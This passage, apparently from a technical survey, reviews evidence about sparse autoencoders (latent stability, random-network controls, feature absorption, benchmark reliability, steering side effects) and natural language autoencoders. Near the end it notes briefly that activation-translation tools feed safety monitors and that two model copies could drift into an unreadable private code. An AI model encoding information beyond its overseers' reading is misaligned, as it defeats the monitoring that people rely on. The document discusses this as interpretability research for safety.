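In larger SAEs, sparsity can work against compositionality. Suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1. The activation for a blue square is their sum, which has length $\sqrt2$. Describing it with two latents gives an L1 penalty of 2, while a single "blue square" latent gives a penalty of 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, an SAE with enough latents will therefore tend to learn nine latents for the combinations instead of six for the colours and shapes.

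To look for such combinations in a real SAE, Leask and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE on the dictionary directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The smaller SAE broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time.

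This is good evidence that many latents in large SAEs can be broken down. It is weaker evidence that the network itself builds "Einstein" from these parts, because the second SAE also imposes sparsity and explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The result is compatible with Peng and colleagues' finding that larger SAEs keep most of the directions a small one finds, since the additional latents can still represent combinations. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the SAE's size to suit the task.

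### The number of active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that there is a correct number of active latents, and that other values give incorrect latents. Researchers usually treat this number as a free choice between a sparser description and a more accurate one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made synthetic data from 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of 11 active latents recovered all the features. With 18, it mixed some features but still found many correctly, and with 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

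A small calculation shows why too few active latents cause mixing. Suppose that two perpendicular features have strength 1, that the second occurs half the time alone and half the time with the first, and that only one latent may be active. The true directions reconstruct the second feature perfectly when it is alone, but leave a squared error of 1 when both features are present, for an average of 0.5. Now tilt the second latent's direction towards the first feature by an angle $\theta$. The average error becomes

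$$\tfrac12 \sin^2\theta + \tfrac12\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

At 10 degrees this is about 0.34, so training favours the tilted direction. Negative correlations have the opposite effect. A latent for French poetry could gain a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

In the experiment with a limit of 5 active latents, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true dictionary and the same limit had an error of 4.88. Researchers who compared the two in the usual way, by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, would therefore reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the limit is too low, some small change to the true dictionary always reduces the error. In a smaller experiment, an SAE that started from the true features moved away from them during training.

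Agreement between runs does not prove recovery. When the limit is too low, the same correlations in the data can push every run towards similar mixtures.

Training runs that recover the true features must agree, but only on the latents that correspond to those features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with 80 features. The average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but between runs it was only 0.77. The comparison with the true features used the best 80 latents, while the comparison between runs used all 160, so the spare latents could lower the between-run score even if no true features were lost.

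For real networks, nobody knows the correct number of active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the number at which the dictionary's directions overlap least, because mixtures tend to share components. On the synthetic data, this gave the correct number, 11. On Gemma 2 2B, it gave roughly the number at which probes using a few latents were most accurate. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents.

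Choosing the most stable SAE could lead researchers in the opposite direction, toward fewer active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable TopK latents fell from 62% to 50% as the number of active latents rose from 32 to 80. The studies used different models, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but stability alone is not a safe way to set the sparsity level.

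### A stable dictionary with unstable latents

Two runs can also learn the same dictionary and still describe an activation with different latents. Nelson and colleagues prove that this is possible. The simplest case of their construction has four directions in a plane:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1), \quad d_3 = \frac{(1,\, 0.5)}{1.118}, \quad d_4 = \frac{(0.5,\, 1)}{1.118}$$

If two latents may be active, the activation $(3, 3)$ equals $3d_1 + 3d_2$, but it also equals $2.24d_3 + 2.24d_4$. Both descriptions are exact, so a TopK SAE has no reason to prefer either. (An L1 penalty would prefer the second, whose latents have the smaller sum.)

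The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that training produces them. Experiments, however, show a gap between the two kinds of stability. In the synthetic test described earlier, the one-step encoder caused runs to differ in which latents were active, but the dictionaries still had an average similarity of 0.94.

To rule out ambiguous dictionaries, Nelson and colleagues use the approximate restricted isometry condition, the weaker form described earlier that covers only groups of latents occurring in practice. For a group $S$ of latents, they measure how far the directions are from being perpendicular by

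$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i} (\lambda_i - 1)^2$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the directions. Perpendicular directions give zero. Two directions with a cosine similarity of $c$ have eigenvalues $1 + c$ and $1 - c$, so the measure is $c^2$. For the four directions above it is 1.32.

They then prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and latents, apart from order and sign, if both satisfy the condition and reconstruct every activation closely. The proof also requires the latents to occur in varied combinations and with varied strengths. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. While formalising the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, they found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak and replaced it.

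The theorem requires far more accurate reconstruction than current SAEs can achieve. With 40 active latents, the error must be less than 1% of the length of the largest activations. The best SAE in the paper's experiments on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.148 on activations of length 1, or a typical error of about 38%. The theorem therefore gives sufficient conditions for stability but does not explain how stable real SAEs are.

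The paper's "identifiable SAE" is a TopK SAE that allows negative latents, so that one latent can cover two opposite directions. Its training loss also includes $\mathcal{R}(S)$ as a penalty. A second version also uses the five-step encoder. The table shows results for Pythia-160M and the vision network DINOv2 as these changes are added one at a time. Overlap is the number of latents active in both runs, divided by the number active in either.

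| SAE | Error, Pythia | Overlap, Pythia | Error, DINOv2 | Overlap, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 40% | 0.217 | 52% |
| + negative latents | 0.177 | 63% | 0.235 | 52% |
| + penalty on overlapping directions | 0.179 | 53% | 0.237 | 59% |
| + five-step encoder | 0.148 | 38% | 0.191 | 36% |

An overlap of 40% means about 23 of the 40 active latents are the same in both runs, and 63% means about 31. On Pythia, negative latents increased stability the most, and the penalty then reversed part of that gain. On DINOv2, the gain came from the penalty. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction on both models but the lowest overlap. The paper reports improvements in both stability and reconstruction, but on real activations no single version improved both.

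When Nelson and colleagues compared how strongly latents were active on Pythia, not just which ones were active, all three modified SAEs, including the one with the five-step encoder, were more consistent between runs than the TopK SAE. Runs with the five-step encoder may therefore differ mostly in their weakly active latents.

### Accidents of training or different views of one geometry?

Unmatched latents may be accidents of the random starting point that correspond to nothing in the network. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues offer a more optimistic explanation. If a concept occupies a manifold, many sets of directions can describe it equally well, and each run may find a different set.

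Suppose a concept's values fill a three-dimensional space evenly in all directions. One run may learn three perpendicular axes, and another may learn a rotated set that includes the direction $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each of the first run's axes. Both sets reconstruct every point, and neither is sparser on average, but the latent for that direction would count as unmatched at a threshold of 0.7.

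The two explanations make different predictions about *groups* of latents. If the runs describe one geometry, the unmatched latents in different runs should span the same subspace and together contribute the same vector to each activation. Changing that contribution should have the same effect on the network's output. If the latents are accidents, the groups should differ between runs just as the individual latents do.

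Gerasimov and colleagues ran part of this test with 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. The main directions of one run's unstable latents captured other runs' unstable latents almost as well as those runs' own main directions did. This supports the optimistic explanation, but the shared subspace is large. Its effective dimension was about 60% of the layer's width, so it could contain many concepts, or structure that doesn't correspond to any concept.

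Other results show that individual unstable latents matter less than stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words. To allow for the difference in frequency, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The stable latents depend on what the network has learned. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, though many still received high-scoring automatic descriptions.

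A third possibility is that one dictionary is correct but SAEs fail to find it. Gerasimov and colleagues illustrated this in a synthetic experiment with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs and matched the true features poorly, although the subspaces they spanned were similar between runs. So a shared subspace does not prove that every dictionary for it is equally correct.

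Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report stability across seeds and to present an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features. This advice is sensible for reconstruction, but the synthetic example shows that a decomposition can reconstruct activations well and still miss real features.

A sharper test would start with a variable whose geometry researchers already know, such as the character count, which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents along a curve. They could train many SAEs, use each to rebuild the curve, and move the activation along it. If the curves and their effects on line breaks agreed while the individual latents differed, the instability would come from the choice of directions. To find out whether one set of directions is still the right one, researchers would have to change single latents and check whether one dictionary best predicts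 the effects on new text.

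## Does the answer describe the network or the constraint?

Even if every training run returned the same dictionary, the sparsity constraint might have produced it regardless of what the network had learned. Researchers can check for this by keeping part of the SAE at random values, or by training an ordinary SAE on a network with random weights. If the scores barely fall, they are poor evidence that the latents describe anything the network learned. Researchers can also check using synthetic data with known features.

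### Recovering known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made synthetic data from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. Each data point was a weighted sum of about 20 features. The SAEs matched the data, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time. All features were equally common in one dataset, while in the other their frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6%, which is closer to the uneven activity of latents in language models.

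| Type of SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With uneven frequencies, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but found almost only the most common features. With equal frequencies, the three types that found almost nothing still explained about 67% of the variance. An SAE with 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions can fit most of a data point using 20 wrong ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit allows fewer alternative solutions.

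These data are unusually crowded, however. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 add noise of about

$$\sqrt{20} \times 0.1 \approx 0.45$$

to the reading of every other feature. By chance, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features then read higher than 1, the strength of an active one. The same estimate for 160 active latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B gives noise of only 0.26. In the less crowded benchmark that Tang and colleagues built, BatchTopK recovered about 85% of the features. Its near-total failure here may therefore be specific to crowded data. Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic data to be harder, because real features are correlated and theirs were not.

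*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests SAEs on synthetic data with correlated features. The data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Many of the features form hierarchies, in which a feature can be active only if a more general one is. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents. When each latent's activity was used to detect its best-matching feature, the best SAEs reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels reached 0.97. Every feature in these data is a direction by construction, so a failure of the linear representation hypothesis cannot explain the gap.

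Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, explained the most variance in the benchmark but recovered features poorly. When the researchers made the features overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed the data better but recovered the features even less well, apparently because they used accidental overlaps to improve the fit.

The ranking of SAE types is less certain. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, which did not include plain TopK. When Korznikov and colleagues tested four types on the same benchmark, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. The two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

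### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three partly random ones:

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can change | What a high score would not require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The dictionary directions | When each latent is active | Learned directions |
| Frozen encoder | The pattern each latent looks for | The thresholds and the dictionary | Learned patterns |
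| Soft-frozen decoder | The dictionary directions, within limits | When each latent is active, and each direction by up to 37 degrees | Large changes in direction |

The researchers used three tests besides reconstruction. The interpretability test scored automatic descriptions of the latents, and sparse probing measured how well a single latent could identify a concept, such as the language of a text. For causal editing, they replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model say that Paris is in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French.

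The paper's main comparison uses the best baseline score on each test, and no single baseline achieved all three. These scores were 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for sparse probing and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for the trained SAE. The next table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
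|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Even the frozen decoder contained some information about the network, because the researchers sampled its random directions to match the overall spread of the real activations.

The baselines do not fully match trained SAEs. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The gap was wider in some places. At layer 19 of Gemma, for example, a trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.81 for sparse probing and its best baseline scored 0.74.

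The scores are still worrying. In sparse probing at layer 12, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above chance (0.5), and the frozen decoder scored 0.19 above it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary can inflate these scores, because some of its 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by accident. A score of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features. TopK did very well on synthetic data but had no special advantage over its baselines here.

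### What the soft-frozen SAE still learns

The soft-frozen baseline did best on causal editing and reconstruction, but it is also the least random. Korznikov and colleagues designed it after noticing that a JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 in the first 5% of training, when most of its directions had hardly moved. In the baseline, each direction can turn during training as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at or above 0.8. They calculate that the chance that any latent starts close enough to a given feature to reach it is practically zero.

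But a latent can learn a lot about a feature without reaching it. Let $d_0$ be a latent's random starting direction and $t$ a feature's direction. In 2,304 dimensions the two are almost perpendicular. The latent may turn to

$$d = 0.8\, d_0 + 0.6\, t$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. If four such latents with different starting points are equally active, their random parts partly cancel, and their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the feature. A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31. With that limit, causal editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and sparse probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

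In both baselines with a random decoder, the encoder still learns freely. The interpretability test depends only on when a latent is active, so it mostly measures the trained encoder. The frozen encoder is a better control. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, which shows that some readable latents, but far from all, appear without any learned patterns.

### Networks with random weights

The other kind of control uses a normal SAE on a random network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. One version replaced all the weights with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, and another did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the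 input. A third was the model before training. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding every time the token appeared.

They then scored automatic descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. For the largest model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores, and the control scored near chance. For the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained version. The successes with random networks resemble those of Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear mappings, although an SAE can impose far less structure of its own.

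One explanation is that the structure comes from the text. Suppose that the input to a random layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is sparse and records which word is present. If the layer multiplies its input by a random matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

A random linear layer changes the dictionary but leaves the latents the same. An SAE can therefore find a latent for the word "after" in an untrained network, and the description "the word *after*" will predict its activity well. Real layers are nonlinear, but this need not destroy the sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a random two-layer MLP and found that an SAE could describe the outputs more sparsely than the original vectors. They leave open whether random networks mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

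Other tests do separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In the randomised models, latents in every layer responded to only one or a few tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues found few stable latents in a GPT-2 with random weights.

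Heap and colleagues also cite a study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess games than in random ones. They suggest that chess differs from language because its useful concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare the way words are. A high description score is therefore weak evidence of learning if the latent responds to a single word, and better evidence if it responds to one idea in many wordings.

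### Splitting and absorption

In a trained network, the penalty can still determine which latents an SAE learns. In feature splitting, for example, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace a single latent from a smaller one. Some SAEs have separate latents for words that start with a capital L and a small l. This does little harm, since a person can easily recognise both and combine them.

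Feature absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a latent in a Gemma 2 2B SAE that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short", which has its own latent. The direction of the "short" latent has a small component along the direction that a linear probe found for "starts with S" (cosine similarity 0.12). Because the "short" latent is strongly active, this component is enough to supply the missing information. When the researchers switched off the "short" latent, the model became much less likely to name the right first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. The network therefore represented and used the first letter of "short", although the latent for that letter was inactive.

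The L1 penalty explains why. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum, $(1,1)$. Using one merged latent instead of two separate ones lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41, as with "blue square".

With colours and shapes, the SAE needs extra latents for all the other combinations, but here it needs none because the word "short" always starts with S. The SAE never needs the "short" direction alone, so it can replace it with one that merges "short" and "starts with S". The other latent then covers words that start with S except "short".

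Training can also reach this solution gradually. If the "short" latent's direction tilts towards "starts with S" by an angle $\theta$, rebuilding $(1,1)$ requires strengths of $1/\cos\theta$ for "short" and $1 - \tan\theta$ for "starts with S". The penalty is their sum:

$$1 + \frac{1 - \sin\theta}{\cos\theta}$$

The sum of the two latents' activations falls from 2 to 1.70 when the "short" direction tilts 20 degrees toward "starts with S", and to 1.41 at 45 degrees, where the "starts with S" latent reaches zero. If "short" sometimes occurred without the S, the tilted direction would add some S where none belonged, and the SAE could not subtract it because its latents cannot be negative.

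Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four perpendicular synthetic features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only with a second, more general one, the first feature's latent absorbed the second feature, and the latents for the other two features remained correct. In real models, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more latents or with fewer active latents.

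### What an optimal dictionary cannot contain

Dorrell derives the same result from conditions that every optimal L1 dictionary must meet. For two latents, let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions and let

$$v = \frac{z_2 - \bar z_2}{\bar z_2}$$

where $\bar z_2$ is the second latent's average over all the data. This makes $v$ equal to $-1$ when the second latent is off and positive when it is above average. Now consider only the inputs on which the *first* latent is off. The dictionary can be optimal only if $-\cos\theta$ lies between the lowest and highest values of $v$ on those inputs. The same must hold with the latents' roles exchanged.

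Sparse, independent latents can meet this condition at any angle. But suppose the first latent is "dog" and the second is "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so $v$ is always $-1$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two directions must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot have separate directions for two latents if one is active only when the other is.

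Splitting and absorption both avoid the forbidden pair, in which a general latent and a specific one fire together. An SAE can split "dog" into one latent for each breed, or keep a "dog" latent that doesn't fire on labradors. Both make the latents mutually exclusive, which the condition allows. The absence of a general "dog" latent in an SAE is therefore not evidence that the network lacks a general dog feature.

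Dorrell also shows that the reduction in the penalty from merging latents leads to further splitting until the dictionary is very large. With enough latents and a very small penalty, an optimal SAE has one latent for every direction in which data lie, measured from the SAE's offset $b$. The finer categories of a larger SAE may be real, but the penalty would produce finer categories even if they were not.

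Dorrell tested the condition on about 3,700 latents of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no pair that violated it. Some pairs did violate it when the same SAE processed activations from other layers, or from French, German or computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loanwords was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. The original data had no such pairs because training had fitted the dictionary to those data, so their absence does not show that GPT-2 has no hierarchies.

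The theory's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet them and still be wrong. They also assume an ideal encoder. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, found that the encoder's design also affects how much the directions of jointly active latents overlap.

### Are the benchmarks at fault?

Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. A tie between trained and partly random SAEs is not very informative if the test cannot detect a difference in quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the most widely used set of tests and found that some of them have this problem.

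Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, to find the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise. This threshold was 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent, so a single run could not establish Korznikov and colleagues' main gap of 0.03 on that test. The threshold for interpretability was 0.016, so their gap of 0.03 there is probably real. Both thresholds come from a different SAE and leave out differences between training runs, so they are only a rough guide.

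Two of the tests, which delete selected latents and measure the effect on probes, failed more basic checks. With 500 latents deleted, both tests' scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. On synthetic data, one test scored a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 imperfect ones, even at its standard setting. The other is the kind of deletion test that Liu and Han used to compare ICA with SAEs, so its failure weakens that part of their comparison.

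Sparse probing did better, since its scores generally rose with the recovery of true features. But the scores can reach their ceiling while recovery is still incomplete. With 16 latents, almost every synthetic SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead of five and can reliably detect differences as small as 0.004 with one latent, but variants of the same type of SAE were still hard to tell apart.

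Poor tests can therefore explain part of the similarity between trained and random SAEs. But this explanation also weakens the case for SAEs, because much of the evidence that their latents are meaningful comes from the same tests.

### Controls for future claims

A high score can have several explanations other than learned features, and each needs its own control:

| Alternative explanation | Control |
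|---|---|
| A large dictionary matches concepts by accident | SAEs with frozen parts, trained on the same data with the same settings |
| The text already has sparse structure | The same SAE method on randomised copies of the network |
| The test or the training run is noisy | Several seeds, and a gap larger than the test's noise |
| A latent has hidden gaps | A search for inputs where a probe detects the concept but the latent is off |
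| The penalty has merged or split features | Synthetic data with known correlations and hierarchies |

Korznikov and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between a new SAE and each baseline separately for every test, instead of giving an overall pass or fail. Separate results matter because the baselines fail in different ways. The frozen decoder, for example, did well on sparse probing but poorly on causal editing, so a large gap on one test does not make up for a small gap on another.

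The comparison with a randomised network also depends on which weights are randomised. A copy that keeps the trained embeddings still has whatever the model learned about individual tokens, but its later layers are untrained. If a latent appears in both this copy and the trained model, the embeddings are enough to explain it. Latents that appear only in the trained model are more likely to reflect something its later layers compute.

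## Do the recovered units match human concepts and predict behaviour?

A latent can reflect something the network learned and still be of little use to people. It may match no concept anyone can name, or it may match one concept but alter several others when researchers change the latent. Most tests measure one concept at a time, so they can miss these side effects.

### Scoring a match

Automated explanation scores a latent's written description by how well it predicts the latent's activity. People cannot label millions of latents by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source pipeline for automated explanation, with five new scoring methods.

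The score depends on which passages the test includes. Suppose a latent responds only to Paris, and its description is "European cities". Random text rarely mentions any European city, so the description will look almost perfect unless the test includes sentences about Berlin or Rome. Heap and colleagues found that high scores also occur on networks with random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare such results to a 2009 neuroscience study. The researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis reported brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures.

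Sparse probing measures how easy a labelled concept is to find among the latents, but not what else the chosen latents respond to.

Another score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), covers several labelled concepts $c_1, \dots, c_K$ together:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_j\, \mathrm{corr}(z_j, c_k)$$

The score is 1 if every concept has a latent that follows it exactly. But suppose "science" and "positive sentiment" have a correlation of 0.9 in the test text, and the SAE has a latent that follows science exactly but none for sentiment. The science latent counts for both concepts, so the score is still 0.95. The concepts therefore have to vary separately in the test text.

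### Four concepts at once

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated about 382,000 training sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They controlled how often certain labels, such as science and positive sentiment, occurred together in training. They scored several kinds of sparse autoencoder and supervised probes on 1,007 separate sentences, using activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

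Probes had clearly higher MCCs than SAEs until the correlation between the two concepts in training reached 0.9. The sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from the difference between the activations for two sentences, was usually the best overall of the methods without concept labels. Its score stayed steady even when the two concepts always occurred together in training, whereas probes and SpaDE began to lose accuracy at correlations above 0.5.

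To find out why the SAEs' MCCs were low, the researchers used a measure of disentanglement:

$$D_j = 1 + \sum_k R_{jk} \log R_{jk}$$

Here $R_{jk}$ is the share of latent $j$'s predictive importance that belongs to concept $k$, and the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. A latent that helps predict only one concept scores 1. A latent whose importance is split equally between two of four concepts scores 0.5. The SAEs scored high, so most latents were specific to one concept. But each concept was spread over many latents, and probes usually needed about ten of them to reach full accuracy.

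These scores suggest that changing a latent should affect only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the latent that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in training. They used probes on the model's final layer to measure how much every concept changed, and calculated

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\text{change in the target}|}{\text{sum of } |\text{changes}| \text{ in unrelated concepts}}$$

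The table shows average selectivity for weak (0.1) and strong (0.9) correlations in the training sentences.

| SAE | Pythia-70M, weak | Pythia-70M, strong | Gemma 2 2B, weak | Gemma 2 2B, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A score of 0.25 means that the unwanted changes add up to four times the intended one. The measure is strict because it sums over many values. Positive sentiment has eight unrelated values, so at a score of 0.25 each of them would change, on average, half as much as the target. That is still a large side effect for anyone who wants to adjust one property of a model. The sparse shift autoencoder did well at finding concepts but was often poor at changing them separately, so a good correlation score does not guarantee precise control.

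When the researchers changed two latents together, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects ($R^2$ of at least 0.98), so the side effects did not come from latents interfering with each other. For example, suppose one latent raises the score for science by 2 and positive sentiment by 1, while another raises them by 0.5 and 2. Changing both raises the scores by 2.5 and 3, so the effects add exactly even though each latent affects both concepts.

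Miller and colleagues prove that an intervention has small side effects when directions overlap only slightly, but their proof assumes that the output depends on the features through one fixed linear map. In a real network, later layers can send two perpendicular features to the same output, so making directions perpendicular does not guarantee small side effects.

The experiment used artificial sentences and unusually strong interventions, which may push activations outside their normal range. It also does not show whether the SAE mixed the concepts or the model itself associates them. If a model has learned that scientific writing often uses the passive voice, intervening on even a perfect science latent might change the voice.

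### The same latent in different contexts

A latent's effect can also vary from one prompt to another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the scores for all possible next tokens changed. If the latent had one consistent effect, these changes would all lie along one direction. Few latents showed this pattern in three kinds of SAE for Gemma 2 2B.

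Part of the variation makes sense, because some latents promote different words in different prompts. In one task, the model sees a random sequence of words, such as "attorney impair georgia all berry", followed by "enlarged", and should answer "enlarged" when the sequence appears again. A latent that helps with copying will raise the score of "enlarged" here and of some other word in the next prompt. Hoang and colleagues call such latents pointer-like, and found that their effects mostly scattered in many directions. Latents for stable facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few dimensions, though usually more than one.

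A latent may perform the same function each time with different words, so an inconsistent effect on the output does not prove that the latent is bad. But a person who reads the description "copies a repeated pattern" must also read the prompt to predict the output.

Choosing a different latent may improve steering. Both papers cite a 2025 study by Arad and colleagues, which found almost no overlap between latents that detect a concept in the input and latents that control it in the output. Researchers who choose latents by what activates them may therefore be steering with the wrong ones.

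### Comparisons with simpler methods

The simplest supervised way to find a steering direction is to subtract the average activation for texts without a concept from the average for texts with it. Wu and colleagues compared such methods with SAEs in the 2025 benchmark AxBench. Mueller and colleagues summarise this and related benchmarks as showing that SAEs are generally worse than probes and differences of averages. They recommend supervised methods for anyone who already knows which concept to look for.

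Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team also published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on AI safety problems.

Some researchers have recently questioned whether learned dictionaries are needed. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so the vector can serve as a ready-made steering direction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Steering with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

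Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons of Inception v1, including the one for cat faces and car fronts. On this account, flaws in the architecture overloaded the later layers, and weak tools made them look worse. With ordinary architectural improvements and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret. Cammarata's general claim, that a network's own neurons are its readable parts, is a working hypothesis. If it is right, the sparsity constraint solves a problem that better-designed networks mostly don't have. Researchers would still need to test for side effects, because a readable neuron can influence several outputs.

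### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to aim for a full understanding of networks by decomposing them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Complete accounts have proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output. Anthropic already bases monitors on tools that do this translation, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

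Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such translator. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same overall plan as an SAE, but text takes the place of the latents. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation $x$ and writes a description $t$. Another, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation $g(t)$. Training reduces the error

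$$\|x - g(t)\|^2$$

The method scores a description by reconstruction because, as Anthropic explains, nobody can directly check its accuracy. The descriptions reached an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8.

Nothing in this error requires $t$ to be readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, and in early experiments some runs did produce garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers prevented this by first training the verbalizer to reproduce summaries. For each activation, Claude Opus 4.5 summarised the text that the model had read up to that point. The later training also includes a KL penalty. If this penalty measures the distance from the starting verbalizer $\pi_0$, as is usual, and has weight $\beta$, then the best verbalizer for a fixed reconstructor writes $t$ with probability

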